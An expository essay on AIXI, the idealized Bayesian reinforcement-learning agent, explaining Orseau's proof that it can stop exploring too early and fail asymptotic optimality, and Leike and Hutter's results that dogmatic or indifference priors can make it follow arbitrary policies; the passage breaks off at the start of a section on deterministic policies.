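# Why AIXI need not be asymptotically optimal: Orseau's non-learnability results

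## The AIXI agent and what asymptotic optimality asks of it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of universal prediction, from the 1960s, with sequential decision theory, which describes how an agent can collect the most reward in a world whose rules it already knows. AIXI doesn't know the rules and assumes only that some computer program could generate its world. It gives every such program some weight, with more for shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. No real machine could run AIXI, but researchers study it as an upper limit, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, still treats it as the theoretical gold standard for an agent acting alone.

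In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI can stop exploring too early and then stay below the best achievable reward forever. This disproved Hutter's conjecture that, roughly, AIXI would end up acting as well as any agent could if given unlimited time. The proof needs only a few definitions, but the result depends heavily on their exact form.

### The loop, value and the effective horizon

At each time step t, the agent takes an action, and its surroundings return an observation and a reward r_t, a number between 0 and 1. The *history* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action for every history, and an *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose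 actions move its motors, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward might come from a human supervisor.

The theory of AIXI allows environments in which the latest observation leaves out relevant parts of the past and the agent cannot recover from some mistakes. Much of the other research on learning from reward excludes the first possibility, and often the second as well. In AIXI's setting, an environment may react to the agent's first action a million steps later. It may also contain a *trap*, a part that the agent cannot leave once it has entered and that may give very little reward.

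Over an endless future, rewards can add up to infinity. The theory therefore attaches a discount weight γ_k to the reward at step k and requires the weights to have a finite sum. Write Γ_t for all the weight from step t onwards. The *value* of a policy π in an environment μ, starting from the history h_t that the agent has when step t begins, is

V(π, μ, h_t) = (1/Γ_t) × the expected sum of γ_k r_k over all steps k ≥ t.

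Dividing by Γ_t keeps every value between 0 and 1, so values at step ten and step one million are on the same scale. V_max(μ, h_t) is the highest value any policy achieves from h_t.

The usual choice is geometric discounting, γ_k = γ^k for some fixed γ below 1. Each step then counts γ times as much as the one before, and the value becomes (1 − γ) times the expected value of r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + ⋯.

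The *effective horizon* H_t(ε) measures how far ahead such an agent looks. It is the smallest k for which Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t ≤ ε, which means that at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight lies beyond the next k steps. Two policies that agree for that many steps differ in value by at most ε, whatever they do afterwards. Under geometric discounting the ratio is γ^k, so with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the horizon is 459 steps, however old the agent gets. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, also study γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), for which Γ_t = 1/t. At step t, half of the remaining weight then lies beyond the next t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. They find this reasonable because people also tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older.

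### The universal mixture

An agent that knew its environment μ would just follow the best policy for μ. An agent that does not know μ can spread its belief over many candidates, and AIXI takes as its candidates every environment that is at least *semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approximate its probabilities from below. This class contains all the computable environments. A *universal prior* assigns a positive starting weight w_ν to each environment ν in the class, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The *universal mixture* ξ is the average under those weights:

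ξ = Σ w_ν ν, summed over all environments ν in the class.

The standard weight is w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment with a ten-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1024, and one that needs thirty bits starts with about a billionth. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* justifies this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Program length depends on the choice of reference computer, the *universal Turing machine* (UTM). *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this choice can matter a great deal.

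As the history h grows, Bayes' rule shifts the weights. The new weight of ν is its old weight times the probability that ν gave to the observations and rewards in h, divided by the probability that ξ gave to them. A deterministic environment that predicted something else drops out at once, while a random one that found the data unlikely only loses weight. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments under these updated weights:

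V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) V(π, ν, h).

AIXI is the policy that reaches V_max(ξ, h) from every history h. This makes it *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no policy has a higher value in the mixture. When two actions tie for the highest value, AIXI may take either, so strictly speaking the definition describes a family of policies.

AIXI is incomputable. No program can calculate K(ν) in general, and Leike proved the stronger result that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that always settles on a correct one. Such programs do exist for policies whose value is within any chosen ε of AIXI's. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter compares AIXI's role to that of minimax play in chess-like games. Nobody can compute perfect minimax play for most interesting games, yet most game-playing programs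 approximate it. The comparison only works if AIXI is the right thing to approximate, so its optimality matters even though nobody can build it.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

No learner can act optimally from its first step in every environment, because it does not yet know which one it is in. A fairer demand concerns the long run, and Lattimore and Hutter put it in two forms. A policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

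V_max(μ, h_t) − V(π, μ, h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the same gap goes to zero on average over time:

(1/n) × Σ [V_max(μ, h_t) − V(π, μ, h_t)] → 0 as n → ∞, summed over t = 1, …, n.

Lattimore and Hutter wrote these definitions for deterministic environments. In random ones the convergence has to happen with probability one.

The weak form allows an agent to keep experimenting forever, as long as the experiments become rare enough. For example, an agent might act optimally except for fifty-step experiments starting at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, doubling each time. If every experiment reduces its reward, the gap jumps up each time and the agent fails the strong test. But by step one million, it has spent only 500 steps experimenting. The gap also opens a little before each experiment, because value includes future rewards, but under geometric discounting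 this adds only a bounded amount per experiment. The average gap therefore still goes to zero, and the agent passes the weak test.

In both formulas, h_t is the history that π produces by acting in μ, and both terms of the gap start from it, so the definitions don't count past mistakes against the agent. Suppose the agent's first action is to press one of two buttons, one leading to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever. An agent that presses the wrong button still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from then on. Lattimore and Hutter dislike this consequence but think it is unavoidable for any learner in a world with traps.

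An older criterion of Hutter's, *self-optimization*, is stricter because it compares the agent's average reward with what the best policy would have earned from the first step. Swapping the two buttons gives another computable environment, so every agent must fall short in at least one of the two. Hutter acknowledged in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal agent, including AIXI, can be self-optimizing in general. This left the question of asymptotic optimality open, because that criterion does not penalize an agent for having pressed the wrong button.

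The definitions strictly require the agent to generate the experience it learns from. A Bayes-optimal policy that takes over a history produced by another policy that explored thoroughly may well know enough to act optimally from then on, but that is a much weaker achievement. According to Leike, one of Hutter's theorems became "a source of great confusion" because its statement did not make clear how its histories were generated.

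### What AIXI learns about its own behaviour

There is one thing that AIXI certainly does learn from its own history. Take any policy π and any environment μ in the class, and let π act in μ. Then, with probability one,

V(π, ξ, h_t) − V(π, μ, h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

AIXI has *on-policy convergence*, meaning that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. The reason is easiest to see when the true environment μ is deterministic, and so gives probability one to what actually happens next. Whenever the mixture gives that outcome a probability of one half or less, the update at least doubles the weight of μ. That weight starts at 2^(−K(μ)) and cannot exceed 1, so it can double at most K(μ) times. If the shortest program for μ is a thousand bits long, the mixture can therefore give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most a thousand times, however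 long the agent runs.

The on-policy convergence guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, as an example with two levers shows. Lever A gives a reward of 0.6 at every pull. Lever B also gives a fixed reward, but the agent is unsure of its size. It assigns probability 0.8 to a reward of 0.2 and probability 0.2 to a reward of 1, so its estimate for B is 0.36. If the agent pulls A every time, it learns exactly what reward A gives. But after a million pulls its estimate for B is still 0.36, because both hypotheses about B predicted those million rewards equally well, so Bayes' rule left their odds unchanged. If B's reward is in fact 1, the agent predicts its own rewards perfectly but misses out on an extra 0.4 at every step. On-policy convergence therefore holds even though both kinds of asymptotic optimality fail.

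Nothing ties AIXI to lever A, of course. A Bayes-optimal policy takes into account what it might find out. One pull of lever B would settle the question, and from then on the agent could use the better lever, for an expected 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 per step. Under geometric discounting this plan is worth

(1 − γ) × 0.36 + γ × 0.68 = 0.36 + 0.32γ,

which beats the 0.6 from lever A as soon as γ exceeds 0.75. A patient agent thus tries lever B without any separate instruction to explore. An agent with γ = 0.5 never touches it, and by its own lights it is right not to.

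### Hutter's conjecture

The case for optimism began with passive prediction, where the trouble with lever B cannot arise because the learner receives the same data whatever it guesses. Solomonoff's method uses the same kind of mixture as AIXI but without the actions, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities for every computable source. Changing the UTM changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. By 2009 Hutter regarded passive prediction as solved, and in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* he called AIXI "presumably universally optimal", though he admitted that the results for acting agents were too weak to remove all doubt. He thought the harder task was to find a notion of optimality strong enough to be interesting but still achievable by some agent.

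The evidence for acting agents was also encouraging. Hutter had proved that if any policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. He applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next step depends only on the current state and action, and the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, so there are no traps. With discounted rewards, his result requires an effective horizon that grows without limit. The lever example suggests why. As the horizon lengthens, an experiment of fixed length takes up a shrinking share of it, so the experiment eventually becomes worthwhile.

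Hutter then conjectured, as Lattimore and Hutter reported in 2011, that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the conjecture in its strong form, but the weak version is the safer reading because Hutter co-wrote the 2011 account. Refuting the weak version also refutes the strong one. Lattimore and Hutter found the refutation "somewhat surprising", since researchers normally assumed that Bayesian agents balance exploring and earning in a principled way. AIXI does weigh the two by a principle, the same one that leads a patient agent to lever B. But Orseau found a computable environment in which, after some point, that calculation always comes out against exploring.

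## Orseau's proof that a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring too early

Orseau published the result in two papers, whose titles indicate which agents it covers. The 2010 paper deals with *universal* agents, whose prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and assumes that they are *greedy* and have a *static prior*. A greedy agent picks every action to maximize expected reward and never experiments for any other reason. AIXI is greedy in this sense but still plans ahead, as the patient agent did when it tried lever B. Computer scientists often use the word differently, for methods that take the best immediate gain and ignore what comes later. A static prior is one that the designer fixes before the agent starts. After that, only Bayes' rule changes the weights, and nobody intervenes to restore weight to a hypothesis that the agent has neglected.

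Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) also assumes that some program can calculate the agent's *horizon function*, which gives how far ahead the agent looks at each step. The proof needs this assumption because the environment in which the agent fails has to compute the agent's horizon, and must itself be computable to belong to the class. The assumption excludes very little, since all the well-known discount functions are computable, as Lattimore and Hutter point out. "Asymptotic non-learnability" means that in some environments the agent never learns to act well, however long it runs.

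The steps below follow Leike's compact version of the proof, which he credits to Orseau's 2013 paper. This version covers every Bayes-optimal policy whose class includes all computable environments, whatever positive weights the prior assigns, so the problem doesn't come from an unlucky choice of prior.

### An environment where exploring costs almost everything

In the environment μ, the agent has two actions, *stay* and *explore*. Staying gives a reward of 1/2 and changes nothing. Exploring starts a period in which the agent gets no reward, whatever it does, and then faces the same choice again. Exploring never increases the agent's reward in μ, so the best policy is to stay forever, which has value 1/2.

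If the agent explores at step t, the rewardless stretch lasts H_t(1/t) steps. This is the effective horizon for ε = 1/t, so at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight lies beyond it. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, the stretch lasts 44 steps at t = 100 and 88 steps at t = 10,000. Those 88 steps are less than one percent of the agent's age, but only about 0.00009 (0.9^88) of the remaining discount weight lies beyond them. Exploring at that point therefore reduces the agent's value from 0.5 to about 0.00005.

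A more patient agent does no better, because the stretch grows along with the horizon. Under the discount weights γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), it lasts 9,900 steps at t = 100 and almost 100 million at t = 10,000. No amount of patience makes an experiment worthwhile in μ, whereas with the two levers an experiment took only one step, so enough patience always made it worthwhile.

Note that μ contains no trap. The agent can always recover from exploring, and it faces the same choice again afterwards.

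### Why the exploring has to end

Suppose AIXI acts in μ and explores infinitely often. At each step t where it is about to explore, its true value is at most 1/t, because it will receive no reward until at most a fraction 1/t of the discount weight is left. Its true value at these steps therefore goes to zero as t grows.

By on-policy convergence, AIXI's own estimate of that value must then go to zero as well.

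But the estimate cannot fall that far. AIXI always has the option of staying forever, which earns 1/2 per step if μ is the true environment. The value of this plan in the mixture is a weighted average over all environments, and none of the terms is negative, so it is at least the current weight of μ times 1/2. AIXI follows the plan with the highest value in the mixture, so its own estimate is at least as high. The weight of μ also never drops below its starting value w(μ), because μ is deterministic and has predicted every reward correctly. Therefore, at every step,

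V_max(ξ, h_t) ≥ w(μ | h_t) × 1/2 ≥ w(μ)/2.

If the shortest program for μ is 100 bits long, this lower bound is 2^(−101). That is very small, but it is fixed and positive, so a sequence that goes to zero eventually drops below it. This contradicts the assumption, so AIXI explores only finitely many times in μ. Let t_0 be a step after the last rewardless stretch.

The argument depends on both of the 2010 conditions. If the agent sometimes explored because of a coin flip or a schedule, its policy would no longer be the one with the highest value in the mixture, so the value of the policy it followed could go to zero without contradiction. If somebody could lower the weight of μ from outside, the floor would disappear.

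When AIXI is about to explore at step t, let q be the probability it assigns to receiving no reward for the whole stretch. The value it expects from exploring is then at most (1 − q) + q/t, because rewards never exceed 1. AIXI explores only if this value is at least w(μ)/2, so once 1/t is negligible, it must assign a probability of roughly w(μ)/2 or more to some better outcome. In μ the better outcome never arrives, and Bayes' rule divides the weight of μ by q, which raises it by a factor of at least about 1 + w(μ)/2. The weight cannot exceed 1, so this can happen only finitely often, and AIXI eventually assigns too little probability to a better outcome to explore again.

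Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. The agent settles on its current behaviour because it now expects further exploration to lose more reward than it would gain. This decision is correct in μ, where AIXI acts optimally from t_0 onwards.

The proof does not determine the value of t_0. It limits how often AIXI explores but not how long it may wait between explorations, so AIXI might never explore at all, or it might wait a billion steps and then explore once more. Simulation can't determine t_0 either, because no program can compute AIXI's actions.

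### The reward AIXI never finds

The environment ν is identical to μ before step t_0. From then on, staying still gives a reward of 1/2 per step, while exploring gives a reward of 1 at every step. This is the simplest change that produces the gap of exactly 1/2 in Leike's theorem.

AIXI chooses its actions from its history alone (with some fixed rule for breaking ties), and up to t_0 its history in ν is the same as in μ. So at t_0 it stays and receives 1/2, as it would in μ. The histories therefore still agree at the next step and, by the same argument, at every step after that. AIXI earns 1/2 forever in ν, where it could have earned 1, and it predicts its own rewards with growing confidence.

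This rules out both weak and strong asymptotic optimality. The weak form allows lapses that become ever rarer, but from t_0 onwards the gap is 1/2 at every step. If t_0 were 1,000, the average gap over the first million steps would be at least 0.4995, and the average tends to 1/2 as the number of steps grows.

The environment ν is computable even though its definition depends on AIXI, which is not, because a program for ν doesn't have to run AIXI. It needs only the rules of μ, which are computable because the horizon is, and the whole number t_0, which can be written in as a constant. Perhaps nobody can find out the correct value of t_0, but one of the possible programs contains it, and AIXI's class includes them all. A different prior or discount function may lead to a different t_0 and so to a different ν. Orseau's result is that every such agent fails in some environment, which is weaker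 than showing that they all fail in the same one.

The example is built so that the rules change just after the agent has stopped exploring, but ν is still one fixed rule with the change written into it. AIXI has given ν some weight from the start but judges it too unlikely to be worth checking. Suppose μ and ν were the only candidates left and ν had probability p. Staying is worth 1/2, while exploring is worth p × 1 plus (1 − p) times something close to zero, so the agent will explore only if p is about one half or more. A program for ν usually has to be longer than one for μ because it must also specify t_0, so ν usually starts out less likely. As long as the agent stays, nothing it sees can shift the odds between them.

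### Why the self-optimizing theorem does not rescue AIXI

Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing in any class of environments where some policy is. An agent that kept testing the *explore* action would eventually discover that it yields more reward in ν, so Hutter's theorem might seem to guarantee that AIXI succeeds as well.

The answer depends on which policy produced the history in the theorem. Leike's more explicit version starts with the history that some policy π produces in the true environment. If there is a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, …, with π_t taking over at step t, whose values approach the optimum *in every environment of the class* along that history, then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the optimum in the true environment along the same history produced by π.

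If π explores thoroughly, the theorem can at best show that AIXI would act well if it took over after π had generated the history. The theorem applies to AIXI acting on its own only if the condition holds along AIXI's own history. Hutter noted this in 2002 and added that the history of a Bayes-optimal policy is hard to characterize, so in practice one usually has to prove the condition for all histories.

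The condition fails along AIXI's history in ν. After t_0, that history consists of staying and receiving 1/2, which fits both μ and ν. Suppose another policy takes over at a late step t, and let D be the share of the remaining discount weight that is still ahead when it first explores. D is 1 if the policy explores at once and 0 if it never explores. The policy loses (1 − D)/2 in ν by waiting and about D/2 in μ by exploring. These losses add up to about 1/2, so the policy falls short of the optimum by about a quarter or more in at least one of the two environments. No sequence of policies can therefore come close to the optimum in both, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI here.

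The theorem does help in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, provided the effective horizon grows without limit. Hutter satisfies the condition with policies that take over at step t and ignore everything before it. Such a policy acts at random for a while, estimates from the results how each action moves it between states, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. Because it can get from any state to any other, random actions keep producing data on every possible move, and making the random phase four times as long roughly halves the error in the estimates. What the agent did before step t makes no difference, so the condition holds for every history, including the one the Bayes-optimal agent produces.

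With a growing horizon, the random phase takes up little of the remaining discount weight if it begins late enough. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), a phase of 1,000 steps takes up half of the remaining weight if it begins at step 1,000, but only about 0.1 percent if it begins at step one million. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, it takes up more than 99.99 percent at any age, and the argument fails. The argument also requires the environment to have finitely many states. No finite list of states can describe μ, because its rewardless stretch keeps getting longer, and a growing horizon makes the stretch grow faster.

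This exception applies to a Bayesian agent that considers only ergodic Markov decision processes. AIXI considers every computable environment, so the theorem wouldn't cover it even if its true environment were a simple ergodic one. The condition must hold in every environment the agent considers possible, and for AIXI these include μ and ν.

### Suboptimal and still rational?

In the abstract of *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, Orseau describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one". There is a good case for this, because from every history AIXI follows a policy with the highest value in the mixture, so any agent that does better in ν must do worse in some other environment. Hutter proved a version of this, called *balanced Pareto optimality*: if another policy gains value over the Bayes-optimal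 one in some environments, it loses at least as much in others, weighted by the prior. Suppose μ has a thousand times the weight of ν. An agent that takes over at t_0 and explores gains 1/2 in ν and loses nearly 1/2 in μ, so by AIXI's weights its loss is almost a thousand times its gain.

However, this defence relies on AIXI's own discounting. Take γ = 0.9 again, and suppose that the agent is at step 100, with t_0 already past. If μ is true, exploring loses it 44 rewards of 1/2, or 22 in total. If ν is true, exploring gains it an extra 1/2 at every step, or 500,000 over the next million steps. Somebody who counted all those rewards equally would want the agent to explore even if the odds against ν were 20,000 to one. AIXI, with the same beliefs, explores only if the odds are roughly even. It is correctly maximizing the discounted reward that its designer specified, but calling it "most rational"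 then assumes one way of valuing the future. The designer can't solve the problem by making AIXI more patient, because every computable horizon has its own version of μ, with a stretch long enough to match.

The defence also takes the prior weights as given. If ν had started with more weight than μ, exploring would have been the rational choice at the same step with the same evidence. Orseau's proof works for any positive prior, so changing the weights cannot remove the failure, but it can change where the failure occurs and how much reward the agent loses. The claim that AIXI is rational in a particular environment therefore depends on how well its prior is justified.

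## How a bad universal prior can dictate AIXI's behaviour

Orseau proved that for every universal prior, there is an environment in which AIXI fails. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved instead that for every computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI imitate it. The policy can be as foolish as doing nothing, and AIXI may follow it even in very easy environments.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites both results for the claim that a bad prior can stop AIXI from learning to act optimally. A better prior can prevent only the failure that Leike and Hutter describe, and choosing one depends on whether anyone can say which priors are good.

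### Why the choice of machine matters little for prediction

For a long time theorists had a good reason not to worry about the choice of UTM. Any UTM can run the programs of any other if it first reads a compiler, a fixed piece of code that translates between them. If the compiler is 200 bits long, then switching machines lengthens the shortest program for any string by at most 200 bits. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the corresponding fact about Solomonoff's prior M. For any two universal machines U and V there are positive constants c and C such that, for every string x,

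c × M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C × M_U(x).

The usual practice has therefore been to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant.

These constants can be enormous. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an example in which a string s records the results of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above one half.

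A predictor that used the second machine would start out far too confident in s, but the first bit that differed from s would refute the hypothesis. An agent may never see such evidence, because a false belief can keep it from taking the actions that would reveal the error.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ built from a semicomputable prior, and a small number ε. They define an environment ν (unrelated to the ν in Orseau's proof) that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates from π, it gets reward 0 at that step and forever after, which they call going to hell.

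A program can compute π and approximate ξ, so ν belongs to AIXI's class and every universal prior already gives it some weight. The *dogmatic prior* gives it far more. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in the class keeps some positive weight through ξ.

While the agent obeys π, everything it sees is equally probable under ν and under ξ. Bayes' rule therefore keeps the weight of ν at 1/(1 + ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1 + ε), however long the agent runs. The agent still learns, because the weights of the environments inside ξ change, but it learns only what happens when it obeys π.

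Suppose the agent has obeyed so far and is choosing its next action after history h. If it keeps following π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so the value of this plan is V(π, ξ, h). If it deviates, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Therefore

value of obeying ≥ V(π, ξ, h),

value of deviating ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

Whenever V(π, ξ, h) is above ε, obeying π is the only optimal action. With ε = 0.1, for example, the agent assigns hell a probability of 10/11. If π has a value of 0.3 under ξ, then obeying is worth 0.3 and deviating is worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, even if ξ alone predicts a reward of 1 forever after the deviation.

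In the earlier two-lever example, a prior that is dogmatic about pulling lever A gives obeying a value of 0.6 and trying B a value of at most 0.09, for every γ. Patience led the agent to try lever B before, but it no longer helps because hell lasts longer than any horizon. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any such lever, or repeating any loop in a Markov decision process, as long as the expected reward is above zero.

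The agent may deviate from π once V(π, ξ, h) falls to ε or below, because it then gives up little expected reward by doing so. If a deviation brings any reward above zero, that reward immediately rules out ν, and from then on the agent acts as AIXI with the ordinary mixture ξ.

A smaller ε makes this less likely. With ε = 0.001, the agent sticks to a policy from which it expects only 0.002. For any number of steps k, some ε is small enough to make AIXI follow π for the first k steps in every environment. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and ξ gives π a positive value after each of them, so we can choose ε smaller than all those values. If k is large enough, the later steps carry almost no discount weight, so AIXI's value at the start is as close as we like to that of π in every environment.

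### Predicting a third of the bits

An agent that plans ahead can do badly even at sequence prediction. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives reward 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each mistake. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average reward of 1/3 per bit. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while guessing by coin toss would get half.

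AIXI does, however, succeed at sequence prediction under any universal prior if its horizon is always one step, so that only the next reward counts. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it." In ν the punishment starts with the next reward, but once the agent has learned the pattern, it expects almost no reward from obeying at two steps out of three. The value of obeying at those steps is below ε, so the agent can try the other bit. With a longer horizon, the value also includes rewards for the bits that the policy will get right later. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, it stays between about 0.30 and 0.37, well above an ε of 0.1.

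### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. It requires a finite lifetime, so that rewards after some step m have no weight. If each action is a single bit, the new UTM can treat the first m bits of every program as a key. It runs the rest of the program on the ordinary UTM, but flips the agent's action at step k if the key has a 1 at position k. All keys have the same weight, so the action that reaches the environment is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the agent chooses. Every policy therefore has the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

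This prior is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. Its UTM has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the UTM stays the same.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy π is its value at the start, averaged over all environments under the universal prior:

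Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V(π, ν, h_1) = V(π, ξ, h_1),

where h_1 is the empty history. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Balanced Pareto optimality, which supported the case for calling AIXI rational, is the same property under another name.

The guarantee holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same prior. In a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built with one prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another. The lowest score belongs to an agent that minimizes expected reward. No program can compute that agent's policy in full, but a computable policy can come close by storing that agent's actions for the first k steps in a table. An AIXI whose prior is dogmatic about this computable policy will follow it.

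An even simpler approach is to keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose an environment, like the one with two buttons, gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and an ordinary universal mixture the remaining 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. In the same way, any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within ε of the highest score under some universal prior.

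Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this dependence on the UTM could be useful because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a UTM on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This makes sense when the user already knows which tasks matter, but it gives up the idea that the highest score identifies the best agent in general, which is what made AIXI interesting as an ideal.

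Ordinary *Pareto optimality* does not depend on how the prior weights environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property under any universal prior, but every other policy has it too.

To see why, suppose some rival policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two must then choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π, which first replays the observations and rewards of that history. If the agent then takes the action π prescribes, it gets reward 1 forever, and otherwise it gets 0 forever. π does better than its rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it only has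 to store one finite history and one action. Policies that do nothing or avoid reward wherever they can are therefore also Pareto optimal.

Self-optimization is impossible in AIXI's class of environments, and Orseau had already ruled out asymptotic optimality for AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that no "nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". On-policy convergence still holds, but it also holds for a dogmatic AIXI, which correctly predicts the poor rewards of the policy it follows.

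### Are these priors too unnatural to matter?

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose a UTM that assigns half of its weight to hell. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural and hope that their results will help researchers find a natural one. But it is hard to define "natural" without already knowing which priors to avoid.

One proposal is to require short compilers in both directions between the chosen UTM and some reference machine. This should limit how much bias a designer can hide in the language. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their bad machines:

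| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the reference machine | Extra bits to run the reference machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the reference machine on itself. The requirement excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a lifetime of a million steps needs a compiler of about a million bits. It works much less well against dogmatism. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, and with ε at one in a million it needs only 20. The compiler in the other direction has to describe π, so a strict limit could exclude dogmatism about a very complicated policy. But many bad policies, such as "do nothing" and "always pull lever A", have very short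 programs, so the test lets through some of the worst cases. It also requires choosing a reference machine, which brings back the original problem.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by using universal machines to rank one another. In the coin-toss example, the strange machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the strange one. This suggests that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. Müller therefore studied a random walk in which a machine reads random bits and, after each bit, may start to imitate a different universal machine. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights.

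Müller proved that no such shares exist. There is an infinite chain of universal machines, which Müller compares to a computer virus. The i-th machine turns into the next, a slightly modified copy of itself, with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that enters at the first machine has at least that chance of following the chain forever and never returning.

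Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but then somebody has to choose the set. Müller also concludes, more generally, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. Relabelling the outputs of any set of machines, for instance by swapping every 0 and 1, doesn't change how easily the machines imitate one another, so ease of imitation can't determine which labelling is the natural one.

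This argument rules out a single natural machine, but a designer might only need to exclude the bad machines. Alexander and Hutter propose a condition for doing this in environments that can also punish, with rewards from −1 to 1. They require each environment to have the same complexity as its mirror image, in which every reward changes sign. An agent that ignores rewards then has an intelligence of exactly 0, which seems reasonable. However, the condition does not exclude dogmatism. For a policy that ignores rewards, it balances a threat of −1 forever with an equally likely promise of +1 forever. A threat of 0 forever is its own mirror image, so the condition still allows it, and an agent that expects positive rewards from obeying would expect to lose them by disobeying.

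A designer could instead pick an ordinary programming language and reasonably expect it to contain no special bias, but there is no invariance theorem for AIXI that guarantees this. In such a language, a program for ν has to describe π and the punishment as well as everything needed for ξ, so ν should start with much less weight than ξ.

Training can't fully make up for a bad prior either. An operator could force the agent to disobey π once, and a single reward above zero would refute ν. But another prior could attach the threat to an action the operator never forces, or to deviations after training has ended. The operator can't test every action, because some may really be disastrous. Whether an untested action is worth the risk depends on the prior. Universality alone doesn't determine which possibilities deserve serious weight, so the designer has to judge.

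Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but they call it a "relative theory" of intelligence because its behaviour depends on the choice of UTM.

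## What it takes to keep learning, and whether an ideal agent should

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in Orseau's environment because it stops exploring, so the obvious remedy is an agent that never stops exploring. Such agents exist, but their optimality guarantees depend on whether they act at random and how far ahead they look. In a world with traps, endless exploration also tends to destroy the agent.

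### Limits on deterministic policies

Lattimore and Hutter extended the negative result from Bayesian agents to all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same history. They proved that if the discount function is computable, no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

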